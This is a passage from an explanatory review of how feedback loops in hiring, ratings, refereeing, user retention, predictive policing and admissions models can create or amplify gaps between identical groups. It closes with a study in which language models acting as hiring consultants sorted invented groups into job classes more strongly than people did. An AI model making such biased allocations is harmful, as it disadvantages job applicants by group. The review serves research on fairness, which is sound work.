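Accuracy depends on the number of people hired from a group, not on the share. If B is three-quarters the size of A, its tipping point falls from 4.04 to about 3.09 and its higher stable hiring rate from 11.6% to 9.7%. If both groups then start with a noise variance of 3.5, A's hiring rate climbs while B's falls to zero. If B is half the size of A, it has no positive stable rate, and hiring from it falls to zero however accurately the firm evaluates it at first. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that, in general, a smaller group needs more accurate evaluation at the start to reach the higher rate, and that this rate is lower than a larger group's. Group size here means the number of people who apply to this particular firm, so a group that is large in the population can still be small in the model.

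The groups start to affect each other if the firm has a fixed number of places and fills them with the applicants it rates highest. With few enough places, a smaller group disappears from the firm unless it starts with a higher hiring rate than the other group, and if the groups are equally large, the one with the lower initial rate disappears. The hiring rates converge if the groups are equally large, the firm has many places and the initial gap is small enough.

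One can calculate where the change happens for two equally large groups under the accuracy rule of the example. Let q be the share of applicants the firm has places for, and let z be the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. A small gap between the groups' hiring rates is then multiplied each round by

zφ(z) / [2q(1 + 20q)],

where φ is the standard normal density. The multiplier is 0.37 if the firm hires 10% of applicants and 1.8 if it hires 2%, and it passes 1 at about 4%. Below that share, equality is unstable and a negligible difference between identical groups will grow.

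### The same loop in a trained predictor

Baek and Makhdoumi assumed the formula for the noise, so they also simulated a firm that fits an actual prediction model. In every round, 5,000 people with ten measured features applied. Their skill was a weighted sum of the features plus luck. The firm estimated the weights by regression, using only the previous round's hires. Baek and Makhdoumi set the hiring bar so that a firm that knew the weights exactly would hire a given share of applicants, and they varied the size of the first training set from 50 to 2,000 people.

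With a target of 30%, every run ended after 100 rounds with the firm hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25% of applicants. Larger initial datasets made it more likely that the firm was still hiring. Groups with too few applicants ended with no hires even when the initial dataset was 2,000.

The simulation shows that the two outcomes do not depend on the exact formula, but it shares one important feature with the theory. The regression includes a penalty that pulls the estimated weights towards zero when data are scarce. With weights near zero, the firm predicts average skill for everyone, and nobody reaches the bar. Baek and Makhdoumi acknowledge that this penalty is a major cause of the result. Without it, estimation errors would on average spread the predictions out and put more applicants above the bar, so the firm might at first hire too many people from a group it has little data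 on. Such penalties are common in practice, but a modeller should check which way a particular system errs when data are scarce.

### If past data never expire

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, assume instead that data last forever. They use a *multi-armed bandit* model, which is based on a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Many firms each hire one worker in turn, and each can see the characteristics and performance of everyone hired earlier. Each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill because it has no reason to take a risk to help later firms learn.

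The true relation between characteristics and skill is the same in both groups, but the firms do not know this and estimate the relation separately for each. A few disappointing early hires can therefore lead them to underestimate a whole group. Komiyama and Noda call this underestimation *perpetual* if no firm hires from the group again after an initial sampling phase.

Whether the mistake lasts depends on how many majority candidates a minority candidate competes against. Suppose that predicted skill is a single characteristic multiplied by an estimated weight. The characteristic has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the true weight is 1. Firms estimate the weight correctly for the majority but put it at 0.5 for the minority. If each round has one candidate from each group, the minority candidate looks better in about 19% of rounds, because the majority candidate is sometimes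 weak. Each time this happens, a firm hires the minority candidate and the estimate improves. If there are ten majority candidates, at least one is nearly always good, and the minority candidate looks best only about once in 5,000 rounds, compared with once in 11 if the estimates were correct.

Komiyama and Noda prove that with one candidate from each group, the average loss from hiring the wrong person approaches zero as the number of hires grows, and discrimination resolves itself. With one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates, where N is the total number of hires, the probability that the minority group is underestimated forever shrinks only very slowly as N grows. This takes only ten majority candidates for about 1,000 hires and 20 for about a million. They prove this second result for a single characteristic.

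In the bandit model, firms learn as much about a group from 100 hires in one round as from 100 hires spread over 100 rounds, and a group they have come to know well cannot become unfamiliar again. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, by contrast, the firm has to keep hiring from the group, which is also why they favour drastic temporary interventions over mild lasting ones.

Both models depend on firms learning about each group separately. If firms knew that one rule fitted everyone, they could pool the data, and what they learned from the majority would correct their view of the minority. Komiyama and Noda justify separate estimates by noting that recommendation letters and exam scores can mean different things in different groups. They assume equal true weights in order to isolate the effect of learning, and they acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic.

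The effect of a small initial difference also depends on whether a job mainly reveals successes or failures. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can employ one of two almost identical workers at a time and starts with the one it thinks slightly better. In some jobs, such as scientific research, the informative events are successes. If none arrives, the firm soon loses its preference and treats the two workers alike. In others, such as flying a plane or guarding a building, the informative events are failures. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm grows more confident in the first worker and never tries the second, so a tiny initial difference leads to very different careers.

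### Ratings that mean more for some sellers

Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, show that a neutral system of customer ratings can support discrimination in online marketplaces. In their model, each seller has high or low quality, which changes at rate δ. The platform shows a good or bad rating for each seller, and after each sale it corrects a wrong rating with probability α. Buyers see a seller's rating and group, and the groups have the same distribution of quality.

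If buyers hire well-rated sellers from a group at rate ψ, the share of them who are really of high quality is

μ = 1 − δ/(2δ + αψ).

With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, μ is 86% if ψ is 1 and 67% if ψ is 0.2. Frequent sales weed out sellers who no longer deserve their good rating. So if buyers favour group 1, group 1's good ratings become more reliable, and buyers are right to keep favouring the group.

By contrast, if buyers bought more from one group's badly rated sellers, those who had improved would shed their bad ratings. The sellers left with bad ratings would be worse on average, so buyers would have less reason to keep favouring them. In equilibrium, buyers treat badly rated sellers from both groups alike and discriminate between the groups only when sellers have good ratings.

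Competition among buyers also limits the loop. A more reliable group attracts more buyers per seller, and discrimination is possible only if this crowding does little to reduce each buyer's chance of a match. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, a high-quality seller is worth 2 to a buyer, a low-quality one is worth 1, and the price is 1. Discrimination is then possible only if doubling the number of buyers per seller reduces each buyer's chance of a match by less than about 10%. That may be realistic on a platform where one seller can quickly serve many customers, but the condition is hard to meet elsewhere.

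If a discriminatory equilibrium exists, at least one is stable, while equal treatment may be unstable. Buyers have no reason to consider a seller's group when the quality of ratings is very low or very high. Improving ratings from a low level can therefore make discrimination possible for the first time, so better ratings do not steadily reduce it. A similar problem arose with rationally inattentive employers when screening became easier.

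### Evaluators who favour work like their own

In some institutions, the people who are accepted later judge new applicants. In *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent*, Siniscalchi and Veronesi (2026) model an academic profession in which established researchers referee newcomers from two groups, M and F. The groups are equally productive, and referees ignore group membership. But referees have a *self-image bias*, meaning they tend to value in others the strengths they have themselves. In the main version of the model, a referee accepts good work only from someone of exactly the same research type.

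Two types are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that 60% of M are theorists and 40% are empiricists, that F has the reverse mix, and that the first referees have M's mix. A newcomer from M then meets a referee of the same type with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and a newcomer from F does so with probability 48%. Theorists and empiricists apply in equal numbers across both groups, so accepted newcomers have the same 60:40 mix as the referees. As on Raab and Liu's line of equilibria, the imbalance persists because the mix has no tendency to return to even. If referees judged only quality, the groups would converge to equal numbers whatever the starting mix.

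A lasting 52 to 48 split is small, but many slight differences can add up. In the calibrated version, researchers have or lack each of ten strengths. Five are slightly more common in M (57% against 43%) and the other five in F. A researcher with all ten is five times as likely to produce good work as one with none. The model starts with 10% women and settles at about 20%. For comparison, Siniscalchi and Veronesi report that the share of women among assistant professors in the top 20 US economics departments stayed near 24% for most of the past 30 years.

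The match is more fragile than it looks. Let ρ be the productivity of the best researchers relative to the worst, φ the share of a group that has one of its more common strengths, and N the number of strengths. Siniscalchi and Veronesi show that an imbalance lasts only if

ρ < ¼(r^(N/2) + r^(−N/2))², where r = φ/(1 − φ).

If ρ is above this limit, researchers with every strength eventually take over, and the groups become equal. With the calibrated values, ρ is 5 and the limit is about 5.5, so the imbalance persists. With eight strengths instead of ten, the limit would be about 3.3, and the imbalance would disappear in the long run. The number of strengths is a rough judgement, so the calibration shows only that the mechanism could be large enough to matter.

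The model's symmetry also differs from that of the hiring models, because swapping the groups leaves the model unchanged only if the types are swapped too, as in Liu, Wilson and colleagues' case with several features. The groups are equally able but tend to be of different types, and referees' bias turns this otherwise harmless difference into a disadvantage for whichever group has fewer referees of its usual types.

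### Users who leave when a service works badly

So far, the system has done the selecting. People can also select themselves by giving up on a product that serves them badly, which is the sampling loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service that retrains in every round on its remaining users. If group k has n users and suffers an average loss L, meaning some measure of the model's errors, its size in the next round is

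n′ = n × ν(L) + b,

where ν(L) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, the service must choose a single number θ. The best value is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their group's best value. Neither group is harder to serve, but no single θ is best for both. Standard training minimises the average loss over current users, which sets θ to the average of the two best values, weighted by group size. If the groups are the same size, θ is 0 and every user has a loss of 1.

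Suppose that users stay with probability e^(−L) and that each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round. Both groups could then remain at 1,582 users. If A is instead larger by a small fraction d, and B smaller by the same fraction, the model moves to θ = d, A's loss falls by about 2d, and its retention rate is multiplied by about 1 + 2d. A therefore keeps about e^(−1)(1 + 3d) times its balanced size instead of e^(−1) times, so the imbalance is multiplied by 3/e, or about 1.10, each round. If A starts with 1,700 users and B with 1,500, they have about 1,910 and 1,370 after ten rounds, and 2,730 and 1,190 after 20. In the long run, A keeps growing while B consists almost entirely of its newest arrivals.

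Amplification can stop if users are more impatient. If they stay with probability e^(−2L), the multiplier is 5e^(−2), or about 0.68, and the groups return to equal size because so few users stay that newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group, dominate the training data. Amplification requires users who are sensitive to errors but still stay long enough for one group's lead to build up.

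Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst-served users. In the example, minimising the larger of the two groups' losses keeps θ at 0, so the difference of 200 users falls to about 74 after one round and soon vanishes. A real service often does not know who belongs to which group, so their method, *distributionally robust optimization*, needs no group labels, only a minimum size for the groups it should protect. It ignores users whose loss is below a certain level and gives extra weight to those above it. In a simulated classification task, standard training served the shrinking group poorly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the robust method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

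Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocomplete with people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English, with autocomplete from models trained on different mixtures of the two. They then rated the system and said whether they would continue to use it. The researchers used 1,000 such responses to simulate what would happen over time. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decrease for the other tweets. The responses came from real people, but the workers were assigned a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and nobody observed whether they actually stopped using the system.

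The method cannot distinguish a neglected minority from mislabelled or malicious data, because both produce large losses. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for loans or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination.

### Participation, choice and synthetic data

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) find in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a fairness constraint on decisions retains both groups equally well only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. Suppose a service accepts both groups at the same rate but misjudges 10% of A and 30% of B, and everyone it misjudges leaves. If 1,000 people from each group join per round, A settles at 10,000 users and B at 3,333, even before retraining on this unequal data makes B's errors worse. Equalising error rates would have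 kept the groups the same size. If people left because they were rejected, the service would need to equalise acceptance rates instead. They also prove that if a group is always treated better when it makes up more of the data, then once its share starts to fall, it keeps falling.

Most of these models let users choose only between one service and none. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) considers several services that learn from the users who choose them. Each improves for its current users and so attracts more people like them. The paper proves that services that update their models step by step can converge to *overspecialized* equilibria, and it proposes that they probe one another's models as a remedy. A group that leaves one service may therefore find another that suits it, but a specialised service has little data to help it win other users back.

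When models are retrained on synthetic data, a group's share of the data can shrink even if nobody leaves. Suppose a language model writes the training text for its successor, and 40% of the original text is in dialect B. If the model reproduced the two dialects in their original proportions, B's share would change only by chance, but developers often set models to favour likely outputs. If, for illustration, this squares the odds of B in each generation, B's share falls from 40% to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. If half of each generation's training text is instead fresh human writing with the original mix, B's share still falls, but levels off at 25%.

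## Add chance and finite populations

Most of the models so far need some difference between the groups at the start, because a deterministic symmetric model keeps equal groups equal. Adding chance allows equal groups to diverge. Nobody knows in advance whether a given borrower will repay or a given student will succeed, and in a small group good and bad luck rarely balance. A model with chance can still pass the label-swap test if swapping the groups' starting states swaps the probabilities of their futures. Such a model has no built-in advantage for either group, but one group may still end up far ahead in a single run.

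### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing systems use records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents such a system as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. With probability λ the officer finds an incident there and adds another ball of the same colour. The other district produces no record that day.

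Suppose λ is the same in both districts and each starts with one record. The first new record is equally likely to come from either. If it comes from A, A has two of the three records and is twice as likely as B to get the next patrol. After two new records, the splits 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3 each have a probability of one third. Every possible split remains equally likely after any number of new records. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. One district or the other therefore gets more than 80% of the patrols in 40% of histories, although both have the same amount of crime.

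If the districts start with n_A and n_B records, the long-run share x follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1).

When each district starts with ten records, one gets more than 80% of patrols in only about 0.3% of histories, but one still gets more than 60% in 37% of them. The crime rate λ affects only how quickly each district's share settles.

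The imbalance lasts because nothing tends to correct it. If A has two thirds of the records, it will on average supply two thirds of the new ones, so the expected share tomorrow is the same as today's. Raab and Liu's line of equilibria has the same neutral stability. In the urn, however, each new record moves the share less than the one before, so the share settles at a value that depends largely on early chance. If old records expire, the share keeps drifting until one district has no records left, and the officer never goes there again.

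### Unequal crime rates

If one district has more crime, luck no longer decides the final outcome. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. With rates of 10% and 11%, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to the second district, but in the model its share approaches 100%.

The proof covers the limit but not the time needed to approach it. A rough estimate of that time ignores chance, so that the first district's records grow as the 10/11th power of the second's. If both start with the same number, the second district's records must multiply by 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, before it gets 90% of patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime. The shift is much faster if records expire, taking between six and seven years if a record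 lasts 100 days on average. However, the system would then hold only about ten records at any time, and chance would often have emptied one district's file before then.

With larger differences and more data, the runaway can be fast. Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of expiring per round. The district with the most past incidents had 609 on record and an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day, while the district with the second most had 379 on record and an estimated 2.82 a day. In 1,000 simulated histories of 1,000 days, patrols converged on the first district, although allocating them in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent it 56.7%. A third district, picked at random, had only seven past incidents on record but an estimated 2.36 a day. The first district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third,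 but about 1.6 times the estimated drug use.

### Reports from residents, and a correction

Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose calls do not depend on where the officer is. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight and both reflect true crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district a long-run share of 53.6%. The correct share is 52.4%, so a small error remains permanently.

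When the two crime rates are equal, any weight on reports eventually brings the patrols back to an even split, though this can again take a very long time. If w is the weight on reports, an early imbalance shrinks in proportion to the total number of records raised to the power −2w/(1 + w). With a weight of 10%, the number of records must grow by a factor of 45 before the imbalance halves, so it would look permanent in a short simulation.

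In Ensign and colleagues' correction, an officer who discovers an incident draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. If A gets 90% of patrols, the system keeps 10% of the incidents discovered in A and 90% of those in B, so the daily probability of a new record is 0.9 × 0.1 × λ = 0.09λ in A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ = 0.09λ in B. New records now arrive in proportion to crime, whatever the current allocation. The system can make the same correction without discarding records by weighting each one in inverse proportion to how often police visit the district, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

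They also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles and elsewhere, by filtering its input without changing the software. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the predicted risk nearby. In 300 simulated years without the filter, the allocation between two districts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With the filter, it still fluctuated a lot, but around the right ratio.

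The correction removes only the distortion caused by where police go. It assumes that officers discover incidents at the true rate once they are in a district. If officers record more offences per visit in one district for the same amount of crime, the corrected system will learn that bias as a difference in crime.

### What happened in a simulated Baltimore

The urn model has two districts and constant crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with Baltimore's neighbourhoods and actual crime records. It simulates 300 days from 1 January 2019 and compares PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with a high density of past crimes. One version uses the last month of data and the other uses a full year.

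Each day, an algorithm allocates officers to neighbourhoods, and each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood. With k officers, the probability that at least one detects a given crime is 1 − 0.5^k, so three officers detect 87.5% of crimes on average. The algorithm then retrains on the detected crimes and any reported ones. Semsar and colleagues tried all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, no reports or a 40% chance that residents report a crime, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each combination 20 times and averaged the results.

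PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five settings it also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police share, and in six it had the smallest average gap in police share relative to crime. But its allocation of police became more uneven across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. The same happened in six settings with the one-month version of hot spots policing and in three with the one-year version.

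Racial gaps changed less consistently. Under PredPol, the gap in police share relative to crime widened in six settings, and the gap in police share alone widened in four. Patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when PredPol used all crimes, and towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. Wherever a racial gap narrowed, patrols were moving away from the group that started with more of them, so a longer run might have reached equality and then opened a gap in the other direction.

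These results show patrols concentrating, but they don't establish runaway feedback like that in the urn. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification was not constant and could subside and return as real crime shifted. Changing crime patterns could also have caused some of the concentration. Measuring the part due to feedback would require a comparison run with the same crimes but with records that do not depend on patrols. In the journal version, Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) explain that they stopped at 300 days because crime and reporting habits do not stay fixed for longer. They add that very long runs might show repeated reversals, or no bias when averaged over time.

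### Identical groups and scarce college places

The college model of Pokharel and colleagues also shows how chance can affect identical groups. Each group has N members, and the college has places for a share α of the whole population. As before, high-potential people have priority and the same chance of admission in both groups. Pokharel and colleagues prove that only one deterministic rule is possible if the college also treats low-potential people from both groups equally and fills every place.

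Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 600 in A and 300 in B have high potential. The college has 600 places and admits two thirds of the high-potential people in each group, 400 from A and 200 from B. Those who attend have high potential in the next generation with probability p = 0.9. High-potential people who miss out still have high potential with probability q = 0.4, and low-potential people who miss out stay low-potential. The expected number of high-potential people in the next generation is 440 in A and 220 in B, so the gap falls from 300 to 220.

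Soon there are more places than high-potential people. Suppose 350 members of A and 190 of B now have high potential. The college admits all 540 and divides the remaining 60 places among everyone else at equal rates. B has more low-potential members, so it gets 33 of these places and A gets 27. The expected numbers of high-potential members are then 339 in A and 201 in B, and the gap falls from 160 to 138. The spare places help the trailing group catch up, although the rule treats the groups identically.

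From then on, each generation multiplies the expected gap by about

m = p(1 − α)/(1 − αp),

which is 0.863 in this example. The gap halves in just under five generations, and both groups approach a high-potential share of αp, or 27%. If p is 0.95, halving takes between nine and ten generations. Pokharel and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 2,000 people per group that started at 90% and 10%. The average time until the gap first fell to one percentage point grew almost sevenfold as p rose from 0.70 to 0.96.

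Parity doesn't last once a group reaches it, because each admitted student still has a 10% chance of ending up with low potential and the failures rarely fall equally on the two groups. This randomness adds a variance of 2αp(1 − p)/N to the gap in every generation. Balancing it against the pull of m gives a long-run standard deviation of

√[2αp(1 − p) / (N(1 − m²))].

With the same numbers, the typical gap is 4.6 percentage points for groups of 100, 1.5 points for groups of 1,000 and 0.5 points for groups of 10,000. A hundredfold increase in population makes the gap ten times smaller. The lead switches between groups roughly once every six generations, whatever their size, provided the approximation holds. These gaps have no regular period, although Pokharel and colleagues describe them as cyclical.

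An observer could easily mistake such a gap for a permanent one. Six generations of 25 years each last 150 years, and the same group will usually be ahead in any two successive generations. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that chance matters little in university admissions, where the groups are large. They think it could matter more among employees competing for promotion or applicants for a fellowship with few places.

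### If the leader gets a small advantage

With the affinity advantage, each member of the leading group who misses college has an extra probability ε of having high potential in the next generation. The group that first takes the lead by chance therefore gains a benefit that helps it stay ahead. Solving Pokharel and colleagues' equations, again with α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, gives the state that each value of ε leads to.

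| Affinity advantage ε | High-potential share, leading group | High-potential share, trailing group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 25% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.06 | 43% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 52% | 7% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% |

An extra chance of three percentage points creates a lasting gap of 15 points. At 15 percentage points, the leading group fills every place and the trailing group has no high-potential members left. In general, Pokharel and colleagues prove that the trailing group disappears from the college once ε reaches

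2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α).

The equations behind these results assume that the same group keeps the advantage forever. In a finite population, the leading group can lose its lead by chance, and the advantage then passes to the other group. An ε of 0.01 produces a gap of about five points. In groups of 100, random variation is nearly as large, so the lead would switch often. In groups of 10,000, random variation is about a tenth of what it is in groups of 100, and a reversal would be extremely rare. In larger populations, therefore, gaps caused by chance alone are smaller, but self-sustaining gaps last longer.

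Capacity affects both kinds of gap. The next table uses p = 0.9 and groups of 100, with the standard deviation as the typical accidental gap.

| Share of population with a place | Average high-potential share without an advantage | Typical accidental gap | Advantage that shuts out the trailing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 27% | 4.6 points | 15 points |
| 45% | 40.5% | 5.1 points | 90 points |

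The accidental gap is smallest in absolute terms when places are scarce, but it is then a third of the average share, compared with about an eighth when there are places for 45% of the population. Scarcity has a much larger effect on the affinity advantage needed to exclude one group completely. An advantage of 2.5 points is enough when there are places for a tenth of the population, but it would have to be as valuable as college itself when there are places for 45%.

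Simulations by Pokharel and colleagues are consistent with this. The researchers gave neither group an affinity advantage, set places for 10% of the population, and recorded the largest gap that arose within 100 generations. When groups had about ten members, at some point nearly everyone with high potential belonged to one group. When groups had about 100 members, the largest gap was still around half the maximum possible.

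In their simulations with a continuous ability score, each of the two groups had 500 members and the same initial distribution. The college admitted the highest scorers and raised their ability by an average of one unit, the initial standard deviation. Children inherited their parents' ability, including the gain from college, with some random variation. Over 100 runs of 500 generations, the leading group held about half of the places in the last 30 generations if it had no affinity advantage. An average advantage of 0.06 units for its rejected members raised its share to about 60%, and advantages of 0.24 or more often raised it above 70%. Higher capacity reduced these shares, but not to half.

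The simulation supports the finding about affinity better than the finding that accidental gaps disappear. Families that attend college gain a unit per generation and keep all of it, so their lead over the rest keeps growing. A small early imbalance among these families could persist, and an average near 50% would not reveal it.

Rules can also enlarge an accidental difference by a limited amount. In *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) model men and women who follow the same rule when deciding how often to contact strangers. Everyone has a preferred total of messages sent and received, and people below that total write more. They increase their activity faster if they receive fewer messages than they expected. If women happen to write slightly more at first, men receive more messages and have less reason to write, while women still receive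 too few and write even more. The process stops when everyone has as much contact as they want. In one example, where people expect incoming messages to make up 60% of their preferred total and start with 20% of that total, a small initial gap grows fivefold. The final gap depends on the size of the initial one, unlike the affinity gap, which ends up the same size whether the first lead was one person or fifty.

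### How to run a model with chance

A simulation draws its random numbers from a *seed*, and the same seed always reproduces the same run. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can check their results, but relying on one seed is risky because it produces only one possible history. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) trained a neural network to place 60 simulated officers where past crimes had occurred, and compared how often police detected crimes involving Black and White residents. With a fixed seed, the average ratio of the Black to the White detection rate in Baltimore was 0.079 for 2018 and 15,714 for 2019.

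Barman and Barman attribute the second figure to patrols leaving White-majority areas, not to an unstable model. Yet their sensitivity checks on the 2019 data, with the same patrol radius and number of officers, produced ratios of 0.087 and 0.084, which indicate a disparity in the opposite direction. Running the simulation with many random seeds would show which result is typical. The measure is also hard to interpret, because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. The average difference between the two detection rates in 2019 was only 1.6 percentage points. The network retrained each month on the city's recorded crimes, not on what the simulated officers had detected, so the swings are not evidence of feedback either.

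The number of runs needed depends on the question. Suppose a modeller wants to estimate how often either district gets more than 80% of patrols in the urn that starts with one record per district, where the true answer is 40%. The margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 runs and about three with 1,000.

The modeller should then report the whole distribution of gaps. In the urn with equal crime rates, A's average share of patrols is 50% whether the districts start with one record each or with ten. This average hides the imbalance within each run because A is ahead in half of the runs and B in the other half. The average size of the gap between their shares, regardless of which district is ahead, is 50 percentage points with one initial record each and about 18 points with ten. Because this measure can never be negative, even a gap that comes and goes by pure chance has a positive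 average size, so the modeller needs a baseline from runs without the suspected mechanism.

Varying the population size, the starting state and the length of the run helps identify what kind of gap has appeared. The three cases below all start with identical groups, and in each the average gap is zero if the gap's sign shows which group is ahead.

| Change to the simulation | College without an affinity advantage | Urn with equal crime rates | College with an affinity advantage |
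|---|---|---|---|
| Run it for longer | The lead changes hands | Each run settles at its own gap | Runs settle at the same gap, with either group ahead |
| Use more people or more initial records | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same size and reversals become rarer |
| Start with a large gap | It fades to the usual random level | Most of it remains | It moves to the same size as from an equal start |

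The last comparison needs a long run, because a slowly fading gap looks permanent at first. If college succeeds with probability 0.99 and has places for 30% of the population, the multiplier m is 0.986. The gap keeps three quarters of its size after 20 generations and takes 48 to halve. A modeller who stopped after 20 would probably call it persistent. It is safer to estimate the multiplier from many runs, calculate the halving time and continue for several times that long. If the estimate can't be distinguished from 1, the modeller can report that the gap outlasts the period of interest, but not that it is permanent.

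## Compare the model with experiments and field data

A model can show that feedback could sustain a gap between groups, but not whether people, firms or software behave as the model assumes. Researchers can test some of these assumptions in experiments because they can make the groups identical. Groups in field data may not be identical, and a gap between them usually fits several explanations.

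### People who choose among identical groups

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths tested whether people form false beliefs about groups simply because they stop sampling too early. They ran two online experiments with 2,404 participants in total. Each participant visited a fictional city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the participant met one resident. If the resident helped with a small business, the participant earned a point worth one cent. In the main conditions, residents of all four groups helped with probability 0.9.

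In the first experiment, some participants chose whom to meet, and the computer assigned others ten meetings with each group. Those who chose met their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. All participants then estimated how many times out of 100 working with someone from each group would earn a point. The average estimates ranged from 86 for the best group to 42 for the worst among participants who chose, and from 93 to 76 among those with assigned meetings.

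Luck explains part of both ranges. After ten meetings with a group whose true rate is 90%, the observed rate is typically off by 9.5 points. The highest and lowest observed rates among four identical groups would therefore differ by about 20 points, even for someone who remembered every result. Luck alone could produce the 17-point range under assigned meetings, but the range among participants who chose whom to meet was more than twice as wide.

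Bai and colleagues obtained a similar pattern from a simulated learner that started with no opinion about any group. Its estimate of a group's success rate is

(successes + 1) / (meetings + 2).

The estimate is 88% after 20 successes in 22 meetings and 71% after four successes in five. Most of this difference comes from the shortage of evidence, because the formula starts at 50% and the city's true success rate is 90%. A participant's low estimate for a group they seldom met may likewise partly reflect a lack of evidence. An employer who acted on that estimate would neglect the group whatever the reason for it.

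The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, tested whether the skewed sample or the act of choosing caused the false belief. Some participants only watched, seeing the same meetings and results, in the same order, as someone who had chosen. Their estimates ran from 89 to 54, compared with 84 to 52 for the choosers and 90 to 68 for people with assigned meetings. The skewed sample was therefore enough to produce the false belief. This matters for scoring systems because a firm that trains a model on another firm's records is also using a sample shaped by someone else's choices. Choosing had a smaller effect than in the first experiment, but the effect was still clear.

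Participants judged the groups more accurately in a condition where the true rates were 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. In that condition, they had a strong reason to look for the best group, whereas when all four groups were equally good, settling on one early did not reduce their earnings.

Participants favoured groups arbitrarily, so these private stereotypes need not add up to a disadvantage for any one group. Bai and colleagues suggest that a collective stereotype could arise if people passed their impressions on. Shared records or a shared scoring model could have the same effect, because many decisions would then depend on the same accidental history.

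### Language models in the same position

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring version of the game. The model acts as a consultant who fills 40 jobs. For each job it picks one of four applicants, each from a different invented group, and is told at once whether the hire succeeded. Every hire succeeds with probability 0.9. The 20 occupations fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, and janitors are low on both. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt, and compared the results with those of 200 people who had played it in an earlier study.

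Their main measure is the *stratification index*, which describes how far each group is confined to one class of job. Let p_j be the share of a group's hires that go to class j. The spread of these shares is their entropy,

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j,

which is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. The index is 2 − H, averaged over groups and runs. If seven of a group's ten hires go to one class and one to each of the others, H is 1.36 and the group contributes 0.64.

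| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten hires per group rarely fall evenly into four classes. Measured from that baseline, the models sorted the groups about twice as strongly as people did (1.14 against 0.59). A group would contribute a score of 1.83 if about 39 in every 40 of its hires went to one class. The index measures segregation between kinds of job, not how many jobs each group gets, so a consultant who gave the Tufa 70% of the jobs in every class and the other groups 10% each would score zero.

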